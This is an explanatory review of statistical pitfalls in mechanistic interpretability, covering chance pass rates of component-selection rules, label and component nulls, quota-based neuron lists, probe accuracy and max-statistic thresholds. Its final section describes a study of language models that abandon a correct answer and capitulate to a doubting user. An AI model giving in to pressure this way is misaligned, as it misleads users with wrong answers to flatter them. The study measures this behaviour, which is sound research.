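# Selection criteria for model components that are satisfied by chance

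## What does it mean for a selection criterion to be satisfied by chance?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. In much of it, researchers score the parts of a model, select those whose scores meet some rule, and then change only those, hoping to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Many such rules select some parts even when there is nothing to find. How many they select depends on the rule, and researchers can often calculate the number before running any experiment.

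### Components, scores and criteria

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of language models, describe the architecture as a stack of layers built around a running total, the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions to it:

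x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention block consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the other available tokens are to the current one and copies information from them into the current token's vector. The feed-forward block consists of neurons and works on each token separately. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the token's vector and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Because every block adds its output to the same stream, researchers can treat the final result as roughly a sum of contributions and remove or alter one contribution at a time. A component is any part that they can score and change separately: an attention head, a neuron, a weight or a layer.

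Researchers might score a component by how strongly it activates, how much the output changes without it, or how well a probe (a small classifier trained on the component's activations) predicts some property of the text. A selection criterion then turns the scores into a list of components. Zhang and colleagues give the two usual forms, which keep either every component whose score reaches a threshold or the k components with the highest scores. Researchers then intervene on the listed components. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average value, steering adds a vector that pushes the model towards some behaviour, and editing changes the weights. If the behaviour shifts, researchers often conclude that they have localized it, meaning that it depends on the listed components in particular.

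### The pass rate

A null is a precise statement of what "nothing to find" means, and a criterion's pass rate is the expected share of components that meet it under a stated null. Suppose a researcher scores each of a model's 1,000 attention heads by subtracting its average activation on control prompts from its average on target prompts. The null is that the two sets of prompts differ in nothing the heads respond to, and that every score is noise, equally likely to be positive or negative. Under this null, the rule "keep every head that scores above zero" has a pass rate of one half and selects about 500 heads.

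If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of the number of heads selected is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16, so roughly 95% of runs would select between 469 and 531 heads. The average is 500 whether or not the scores are independent, but if they rise and fall together, the count can vary much more from run to run.

Other rules give different results on the same noise. The figures below are calculations that assume independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation.

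| Rule | Pass rate | Heads selected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Score above zero | 50% | about 500 |
| Score above 1.64 standard deviations | 5% | about 50 |
| Score above 3.09 standard deviations | 0.1% | about 1 |
| The 20 highest scores | 2% | always exactly 20 |

The top-20 rule returns 20 components whatever the data are like, so the length of the list is not evidence of anything. The scores on the list can also look strong by chance. On the same assumptions, the highest of 1,000 noise scores is on average a little more than three standard deviations above zero.

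When a criterion has a high pass rate, some of the selected components may still have a real effect. Suppose 600 of 1,000 heads score above zero, when 500 would be expected by chance. If heads with a real effect always score positive and the others do so half the time, 200 of the selected heads have a real effect and 400 passed by chance. The criterion gives no way to tell which are which.

### Two kinds of nothing

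So far, "nothing to find" has meant that the scores carry no information about the target. Under this hypothesis, called the label null, swapping the labels "target" and "control" would not change the distribution of the scores. Researchers can test it by shuffling the labels and scoring the components again.

A selection can also be meaningless when the scores are genuine, because the information, or the control over the behaviour, may be so widespread that the choice of components makes no difference. The component null is the hypothesis that exchanging the selected components for others of the same kind would not change the effect of the intervention. Shuffling labels cannot test this, so researchers have to intervene on other components and compare the effects.

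*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a toy model. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Any sensible score will find that A carries the input perfectly, so A's score rejects the label null as firmly as any score could, and the same is true of B. Setting either node to zero while keeping the other leaves the output equal to X. A researcher who tested A first could therefore report a faithful one-node explanation, and a colleague who started with B could report a different one. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help to choose between them, because they are the same size, but a richer intervention does. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 turns the output to 1, which no explanation based on B alone can predict, and forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation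 based on A alone. Only the explanation that includes both nodes is consistent with both results. Méloux and colleagues point out that they knew which interventions would separate the pathways in this model, and that finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

Real transformers contain much of this redundancy. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review experiments in which researchers removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance. They also warn that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, but removing both may have a large one. The component null can also hold for steering. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), 5 of 24 randomly drawn heads worked just as well for changing a model's truthfulness.

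Geneticists drew the same distinction earlier, in testing whether a set of genes behaves differently in sick and healthy people. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) separates methods that test each set on its own from methods that test it against the remaining genes. *Gene Set Analysis* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2020) links each kind of test to a procedure. Shuffling the sick and healthy labels tests whether the set differs between the two groups at all, while drawing random sets of genes tests whether it differs more than other genes do. The parallel with the component null is not exact, because geneticists compare measurements and interpretability researchers compare the effects of interventions, but the same logic applies.

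Their review also shows how an unchecked pass rate can mislead. One method marked 42% of the gene sets in a pancreas dataset as significant, almost five times as many as a second method. When researchers shuffled the labels so that almost no real association could remain, the first method still marked many gene sets as significant, while the second marked almost none.

Rejecting the component null does not guarantee that the scores contain information about the target, either. A score with no such information might happen to favour heads with large outputs, and intervening on those heads may well disturb the model more than intervening on random ones. The selected set would then differ from random sets for reasons unrelated to the target. The comparison therefore needs matched controls, which are random sets that share properties such as layer with the selected set.

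A successful intervention can seem to establish three things at once, but each needs separate evidence. The first is that the score reflects a real difference between target and control, which the label null tests. The second is that other components would not have done as well as the selected ones, which the component null tests. The third is that the intervention is narrow, meaning that it touches few components and alters only the target behaviour. Rejecting both nulls would not establish this, because neither involves measuring any other behaviour. The small number of components may also be the researchers' choice rather than a finding. *LocUS* (2026), a paper on steering individual heads, notes that earlier work on head steering set the number of heads by hand or tried a range of values.

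*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a similar complaint about validating a suggested component by editing its weights. An edit that changes the behaviour does not on its own show that the component was necessary or that it was the best place to edit. *Interpretability As A Science*, a blog post on hypothesis testing, separates two questions: whether a part of a model performs one function better than it performs others, and whether some other part performs that function better. The answers can differ, so a researcher has to decide which question to test.

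### The dead salmon

A well-known warning about selection by chance comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. Sixteen voxels were significant at a standard cutoff of p < 0.001 with a minimum cluster of three voxels. None were significant after either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, even at much looser thresholds.

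When there is no signal, a cutoff of 0.001 applied to 8,064 exact tests lets through about eight voxels on average. The analysis also smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels resemble one another and pass in clusters, so 16 is not surprising. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues distinguish these chance passes from a related problem. If researchers choose voxels because they correlate with something and then report the strength of that correlation from the same data, the reported strength will be inflated, even if the voxels are the right ones. Anyone who selects attention heads and evaluates them on the same prompts runs the same risk.

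Méloux and colleagues argue that several kinds of interpretability method produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit null. Their preferred nulls include randomized copies of the network. In one experiment, they trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies.

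The comparison with the salmon is loose because the fish had no response to the photographs at all, whereas a random network still passes on information about its input. The sentiment probes found real information and would presumably pass a test with shuffled labels, but they did not show that BERT's training had put it there. A random network is therefore another kind of null, which tests where the information comes from, and it should not replace the label null or the component null. Some probes do beat this null: probes for parts of speech did so in BERT's middle layers, and probes for the latitude and longitude of places did so clearly in the final layers of Pythia-160m, a small language model.

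### Trained and random transformers

The most thorough comparison of this sort concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries, known as latents, are not components of the original model, but researchers score and select them in much the same way. In automated interpretability, a common scoring method, one language model writes an explanation of a latent based on passages that activate it, and a judge then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active.

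In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. Some of these randomized versions kept the original table of token vectors, and others randomized it too. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, which removes any consistent link between a token and its representation. They drew 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the main test, "fuzzing", the judge sees a passage with some tokens highlighted correctly and others incorrectly, and decides which highlights fit the explanation.

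For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the accuracy curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. A researcher who kept latents above some cutoff on this score would therefore probably keep a similar share from an untrained network as from a trained one. However, Heap and colleagues compared aggregate curves and did not calculate pass rates. The gap was wider in the smaller models, and they cite earlier work in which the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

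In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead made parts of the autoencoder random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when probing for concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when editing the model's behaviour. In some of these baselines, the random parts could still change during training. In one version, each dictionary direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start. Still, one would expect a larger gap if high scores required a well-learned dictionary.

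Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something in trained models, and one of their measurements suggests that they do. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few, such as every occurrence of "trainers", and this did not change with depth. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still had explanations that fit.

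## Does a short list of selected components show that a behaviour is localized?

A short list of components is evidence that a behaviour is localized only if the selection rule could have produced a long one, and many published rules could not have done so. Any top-k or top-percent rule, such as the top-20 rule, returns a fixed number of components. It depends only on the order of the scores, so scaling every score down almost to zero leaves the list unchanged. The same is true of a list of the k heads with the most accurate probes. Removing from one top-percent list the components that appear in another cannot make the list longer. Rules that use a standard-deviation cutoff or a p-value don't set the length explicitly, but they often return a few percent of the components even when there is nothing to find.

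### Language neurons

One example of a quota comes from the search for language-specific neurons in multilingual models. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a method called language activation probability entropy (LAPE) and concluded that a model's proficiency in a language is "predominantly due to a small subset of neurons".

Researchers who use LAPE run text in each language through the model. For every feed-forward neuron j and language k, they record r(j,k), the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive. They rescale these shares to add up to 1 and compute their entropy, a measure of how evenly the neuron's activity is spread over the languages:

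p(j,k) = r(j,k) / Σₘ r(j,m)

LAPE(j) = −Σₖ p(j,k) log p(j,k)

With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores log 7, or about 1.95, and a neuron active in only one scores 0. A neuron active on 40% of Japanese tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language scores about 0.95.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 21 languages. They first kept only neurons whose activation share exceeded the 95th percentile of all activation shares in at least one language. From these, they selected the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to a quota varied from 1% to 5%. They then assigned each selected neuron to every language in which its share exceeded that percentile.

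The activity filter is useful because it removes neurons that are active on so few tokens that they could get a low entropy by luck. Suppose a neuron is active on only three tokens in the sample. If the seven languages are equally represented, there is about a 2% chance that all three tokens come from the same language, which would give the neuron the lowest possible entropy.

It does not make the length of the list informative, though. If the percentile is taken over all pairs of a neuron and a language, 5% of the pairs exceed it. Each neuron has only one pair per language, so at least 5% of neurons must pass the filter, which is enough to fill any quota up to 5%. If the final assignment uses the same percentile, it cannot shorten the list, because every neuron that passed the filter exceeds the threshold in at least one language.

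*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which is 1% of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, rounded down. If a researcher shuffled the language labels, each neuron would be about equally active under every label, so nearly all the entropies would be close to the maximum. The rule would still return 4,587 neurons. Any evidence of specialization therefore comes from how low the entropies are, rather than from the number of neurons selected.

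The quota also doesn't fix how many neurons each language gets. With a 1% quota, Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan and 681 for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, and Swedish and Danish shared about three quarters of theirs. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that English had the fewest neurons in every model it examined, and suggests that English relies on more widely distributed features. These differences are real, but each count also depends on which other languages are included under the same quota. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds and selects the same number of neurons for every language to make comparisons easier.

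A neuron's place on the list does not guarantee that it matters for the language, either. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaced the activations of each language's neurons with their average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Replacing LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage. The paper's own method compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values, and replacing the English neurons it found did considerable damage. So English does depend on particular neurons in this model, but LAPE selected different ones.

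*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted LAPE to the latents of sparse autoencoders and dropped the quota. To qualify, a latent had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, and its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half of its highest rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million latents qualified.

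The count of 540 is informative because it could have been zero. Andrylie and colleagues used at least 40,000 tokens per language. At that sample size, the measured rate of a latent that is active on 10% of tokens would vary by only about 1.5% of its value, if tokens are independent. Shuffled labels would therefore almost never produce the required twofold difference between languages, so the pass rate under the label null is close to zero. The exact count still depends on their thresholds.

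### Cutoffs in standard deviations

Another common rule keeps every component that scores more than two standard deviations above the average. The number that pass depends only on the shape of the distribution of scores. The figures below are calculations for a model with 1,024 heads.

| Distribution of scores | Share that passes | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 0 |
| Normal | 2.3% | about 23 |
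| Absolute value of a normal score with mean zero | 4.5% | about 46 |
| Exponential | 5.0% | about 51 |
| Any distribution | at most 20% | at most 204 |

The last row follows from Cantelli's inequality, by which at most 1/(1 + c²) of any distribution can lie c or more standard deviations above its mean. With c = 2, this is one fifth, so the rule cannot show that a property is widespread. If a quarter of the heads scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which puts the cutoff at about 1.12. No head would pass, even though the heads fall into two obvious groups.

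*LocUS* uses this rule to choose attention heads for steering. It starts with a list of about 140 words that distinguish two kinds of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space, and a head's score is the share of its output that a combination of at most 50 of these directions can reproduce. *LocUS* keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the mean for the whole model.

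In three models with 960 or 1,024 heads, the rule selected between 32 and 49 heads, or 3.1% to 5.1%. In a larger model with 6,080 heads, it selected between 166 and 186, or about 3%. When the researchers took the toxicity word list and scores from a different set of texts, the count in two of the models fell to 19, or 1.9%. Scores unrelated to the target could produce any of these shares if their distribution had the right shape. A list of unrelated words would probably also select some heads, because some heads always match a given list better than others.

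*LocUS* has better evidence of sparsity than the counts. It sorted the heads by score and found that only a few scored highly, whereas probes could read the property from a broad set of heads. Steering only the selected heads also worked better than steering every layer. However, *LocUS* scaled up the steering vectors to keep the total size of the intervention roughly constant, so part of the gain may come from concentrating the intervention in a few heads, regardless of which heads are chosen. Steering the same number of random heads with the same scaling would show how much of the gain depends on the selection.

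Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, use a variant of the rule in mixture-of-experts models, which split feed-forward layers into parallel modules called experts. They want to find the neurons most involved in safety behaviour within the shared experts, the modules that process every token. For each neuron j, they subtract its average activation on benign prompts from its average on harmful prompts. They then standardize the absolute value of this difference, |d(j)|, using the mean m and standard deviation s of the absolute differences in the same expert, and keep the neuron if

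(|d(j)| − m) / s > 2

If the differences are normally distributed around zero, 4.5% of neurons pass. That would be about 23 of the 512 neurons in the smallest shared expert studied, and about 254 of the 5,632 in the largest. Shuffling the harmful and benign labels would make the differences smaller, but m and s would shrink with them, so about the same share would pass unless the shape of the distribution changed.

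Meng and colleagues describe safety-critical neurons as a sparse subset of about 3%. They take this figure from two earlier papers and do not present it as a count made with their own rule. If scores were normally distributed, the rule would select 2.3% of neurons if it kept only large positive differences and 4.5% if it used absolute values. A rule of this kind could therefore produce a figure near 3% whether or not safety behaviour is localized. However, their method does not depend on localization. They use the list to decide which parts of the experts to protect from change during further training, and a fixed share is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

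### A separate test for every neuron

Without a correction for the number of tests, a significance cutoff of p < 0.05 would select about 22,900 neurons by chance in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used an uncorrected test to look for neurons in Llama 3 that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. For each of 2,400 unfinished sentences, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the next word and marked the top 5% in each layer. In each layer, they then kept the 100 neurons marked most often for each part of speech. They used a chi-squared test to check whether each neuron's marks were spread over the four categories in the same proportions as the sentences, and kept the neurons with p < 0.05. According to their counts for each layer, they tested 6,623 neurons and kept 5,228.

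If 5% of the neurons passed by chance, that would account for only about 331 of these, and this version of the test is stricter than that. For a neuron marked for a share q of the sentences, its statistic equals (1 − q) times that of the standard test of independence, so a neuron marked for half the sentences would pass by chance only about 0.1% of the time. However, they chose and tested the neurons on the same sentences, which inflates the results, as Bennett and colleagues warned about in brain imaging.

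The second half of the data avoids this problem. Classifiers that used only the selected neurons' activity predicted the next word's part of speech with an average accuracy of 84%, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun", so the neurons do carry information about grammar.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues stress that the selected neurons are only 1.1% of the total, but their method had already limited that share before any significance test. In each layer, they shortlisted 100 neurons for each of four categories, which gives between 100 and 400 neurons depending on how far the categories overlap. Over 32 layers, that is 0.7% to 2.8% of the model's neurons. If they had kept 200 neurons per category, the final share would probably have been larger.

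They also disabled the selected neurons, which changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6%. However, they had shortlisted the selected neurons for their large contributions to the output, and disabling such neurons might disturb any kind of prediction. The 1,395 neurons that were shortlisted but failed the test would make a fairer comparison than random neurons.

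*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) corrects for the whole search. Knauer and Rodner looked for neurons that respond to a single medical diagnosis in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each diagnosis, they ranked the model's 2,304 neurons by how much information their activations carried about that diagnosis. A neuron's first p-value was the share of neurons that did at least as well. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would therefore select the top 5% of neurons, about 115 for every diagnosis, and the best neuron would always get a p-value of about 0.0004, even on pure noise.

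Knauer and Rodner added a second p-value for selectivity, which measures how far a neuron favours one diagnosis over the others. They applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the smaller p-value by the total number of tests (two for each pair of a neuron and a diagnosis). If the individual tests are valid, this keeps the probability of any chance pass to at most 5%. The correction also means that a high rank can never be significant without selectivity.

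Knauer and Rodner applied the test to the most promising neuron in each of four prediction tasks. Two were significant, with corrected p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006. In another task, the neuron had the highest possible rank for its diagnosis but low selectivity, and its corrected p-value was 1.00. This rule normally selects no neurons when there is nothing to find, so even one selected neuron is evidence of a real effect. However, the correction can hide real but modest effects, and the p-values depend on scores being independent across neurons and diagnoses, which Knauer and Rodner acknowledge is not realistic.

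### What would show sparsity

Researchers can reasonably reply that a quota is a limit they chose, not a finding. Someone who wants to alter few components has to stop somewhere, and a fair comparison of two scoring methods requires lists of equal length. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* also keeps a fixed percentage of neurons, and compares its method with LAPE using the same number of neurons at every setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages was four to eight times higher for its neurons than for LAPE's, and it fell steadily as the quota grew. The order of the neurons was therefore informative, although the length of the list was not.

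To show that few components matter, a researcher needs evidence that does not depend on the length chosen for the list. A gap in the scores could provide it. If 20 heads score above 8 and all the others score below 3, any cutoff between 3 and 8 gives the same 20 heads. The gap has to be wider than noise would produce. Among 1,000 independent normal scores, the highest exceeds the second highest by about 0.3 standard deviations on average.

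Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, report a case without a gap. They studied attention heads that link frames in video-generating models, and looked for heads whose attention became concentrated on a few frames during training. To be selected, a head had to pass a test against simulated training curves, corrected for the number of heads, and its concentration score, which runs from 0 to 1, had to rise by more than 0.1. In the four main runs, this rule selected between 16 and 75 heads out of 448 or 588.

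The corrected test alone kept between 226 and 496 heads, so most of the sparsity comes from the cutoff of 0.1, as Ha and colleagues point out. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds produced 75 and 26 selected heads, because many heads were close to the cutoff. Ha and colleagues conclude that a minority of heads becomes much more concentrated but that no particular percentage is reliable. The first conclusion is well supported. Some heads qualified in every run, including with a cutoff of 0.2, and in one run the average concentration of the 16 selected heads rose from 0.26 to 0.49 while the average for all heads fell from 0.25 to 0.11.

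A researcher can also lengthen the list step by step and see whether the effect of the intervention levels off. Gurgurov and colleagues did this when they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer simple questions in a different language from the question's. They switched off the neurons of the original language and boosted those of the target language.

| Share of neurons selected | Answers in the target language | Gain from the last step |
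|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.3% | |
| 2% | 48.0% | 5.7 points |
| 3% | 52.3% | 4.4 points |
| 4% | 54.7% | 2.3 points |
| 5% | 55.4% | 0.8 points |

Each step added about 4,600 neurons to the pool, and the last step raised success very little. This is better evidence of sparsity than the 1% quota, and it suggests that the useful neurons extend well beyond the first 1%. But success may also have levelled off because the remaining failures were in languages that the model handles poorly, where boosting more neurons would not help. Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages with less training data were harder to force. Repeating the experiment with neurons added in random order would help to distinguish the two explanations. If random order needed far more neurons to reach the same level of success, the effect would depend on a small group, but if the two curves were similar, the ranking would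 have contributed little.

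## Does high probe accuracy single out a head?

High probe accuracy singles out a head if chance is unlikely to have produced such a score in any of the heads tested and most other heads score clearly lower. Unlike many other scores, accuracy has a known chance value, since a useless probe on a balanced yes-or-no task is right half the time on average. But that average applies to a head chosen in advance. Researchers who rank heads look at the best of several hundred, which can score above 50% by chance even if every probe is useless.

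### Ranking heads by probe accuracy

A linear probe multiplies each number in a head's output by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one probe for every attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones:

p(true) = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output at the last token of a question and its answer, θ is the list of weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads (*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, 2026), so there were 1,024 probes.

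The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Pairing each question with several true and false answers gave 5,918 examples. Li and colleagues trained the probes on four fifths of them, measured accuracy on the rest, and kept the K heads with the highest accuracy. While the model writes an answer, the method shifts the output of each selected head at every token:

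x → x + ασv

The vector v points from false towards true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs in that direction, and α sets the strength. The paper uses K = 48, or 4.7% of the heads, and α = 15, chosen after trying a range of values.

The best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached a probe accuracy of 83.3%, while many others did no better than chance. Li and colleagues also tried steering every head. This raised the score on their main measure, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, from 30.5% to 35.4%, while steering only the selected heads raised it to 42.3%. The difference is a reason to steer fewer heads, but showing that the choice of heads matters would require steering other heads instead of the selected ones.

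### The best of many useless heads

Suppose that no head carries any information about the target and that the validation set has 100 balanced items. Each probe's accuracy then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 1,024 independent normal values is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected accuracy of the best head is

50% + 3.25 × 5% ≈ 66%

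A head chosen in advance would reach that accuracy less than once in 1,000 attempts. The 48 best heads would average about 60% accuracy, even though none of them carries any information about the target. This selection effect shrinks as the validation set grows. These figures are calculated under the same assumptions.

| Validation items | Standard deviation of one head | Expected accuracy of the best of 1,024 |
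|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 66% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 59% |
| 600 | 2.0 points | 57% |
| 1,184 | 1.5 points | 55% |

The last row corresponds to a fifth of the TruthfulQA examples. The dataset averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time. From that baseline, chance would raise the best head's accuracy only to about 61%. Chance can't explain an accuracy of 83.3%, though it could easily determine which heads just make the top 48. It also has a larger effect when there are fewer examples, and Li and colleagues chose K and α using only 5% of the questions for validation, or roughly 300 examples.

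Heads in the same model are not independent, because they read from the same residual stream. If the accuracies of every pair of heads have correlation r, the expected best accuracy is 3.25 × √(1 − r) standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.7 and 100 items, the expected best is 59%, compared with 66% for independent heads. If all the heads made identical predictions, it would be 50%, since there would be only one set of guesses.

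However, correlated heads also tend to score high or low together by chance, so the best score varies more from one dataset to the next. In this example, the level that the best head exceeds only 5% of the time falls from about 69% to about 66%, which is less than the average falls. To avoid guessing the correlation, researchers can shuffle the labels, apply the same shuffle to every head, record the best score, and repeat. The 95th percentile of these best scores is a max-statistic threshold that accounts for the correlation between heads.

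Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied such a threshold to the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. Each head's score was the rank correlation between differences in its outputs for descriptions of demographic groups and differences in how those groups answer real surveys. Robbani calculated the scores separately for six kinds of group, such as combinations of age and political party. Shuffling the groups gave each kind its own threshold for the best head, between 0.34 and 0.46. With the groups unshuffled, the best heads scored between 0.45 and 0.74, and each exceeded the threshold for its kind of group.

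Choosing the best head had still inflated the scores. When Robbani chose heads on one part of the data and scored them on another, the 0.74 fell to around 0.6 and the 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. For combinations of race and religion, which gave the weakest result, the highest-scoring head kept changing when Robbani resampled the data. A researcher could therefore be confident that some head carries this information but not know which one. One head in layer 11 was more reliable, with significant scores for all six kinds of group even after a correction for 1,024 tests.

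### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

A probe can also score well because it is good at learning, regardless of what the head represents. A validation set exposes probes that memorize individual examples, but not those that memorize words, because the same words occur in the training and validation sets.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. Since no rule of grammar predicts the random tags, the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

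selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one can learn almost any labelling of words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

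Selectivity can also change which component looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompting method reached about 74% on a control task with such labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies each word already contains much of what a probe needs for the control task.

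More recent work tailors the random labels to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

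Control tasks do not remove the best-of-many effect, though. A researcher who calculates selectivity for 1,024 heads and reports the highest value still needs a threshold for the maximum across all of them.

### A gate that rejected the strongest head

The correct threshold is sometimes the lower one. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for heads that indicate whether a language model is about to give in to a user. In their setup, the model answers a trivia question correctly, the user objects ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), and the model either keeps its answer or switches to a wrong one. They tested eight models with 568 questions and four types of objection, including simple doubt and emotional appeals.

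For every head, they took questions that had produced both outcomes and averaged the difference between the head's outputs when the model gave in and when it held firm. They then scored each question using a direction calculated from the others. To pass, a model's best head had to meet three conditions:

- an AUROC of at least 0.70
- an AUROC above the mean plus two standard deviations of that head's own scores with shuffled labels
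- an AUROC above the max-statistic threshold for all heads, from 200 shuffles

They shuffled outcomes only within each question, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not produce a high score.

| Model | Heads | Best AUROC | Max-statistic threshold | Heads above it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 | fail |
| Qwen-1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 | fail |
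| Qwen-3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 | pass |
| Qwen-7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 | fail |
| Qwen-14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 | fail |
| Llama-1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 | fail |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 | fail |
| Llama-8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 | fail |

The smallest model shows why the max-statistic threshold is necessary. Its best head scored 0.742, higher than the best head in Llama-8B, but only 17 questions produced both outcomes. With so few questions, the best of 336 heads can score that high by chance.

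Qwen-7B's best head scored 0.840, the highest in the study, and beat the threshold of 0.821 that accounts for the search over all 784 heads. It failed because the head's own threshold, from the second condition, was 0.924. A correction for 784 heads should normally be stricter than a test of one, but it was more lenient for 150 of the heads in this model. Qwen-14B and Llama-8B failed for the same reason. Only Qwen-3B passed, by 0.006, with three heads scattered over layers 2, 29 and 35. Aamir and Bin Adil interpret this as noise, which is plausible because if eight independent models contained no signal, there would be a 34% chance of at least one beating a 5% threshold.

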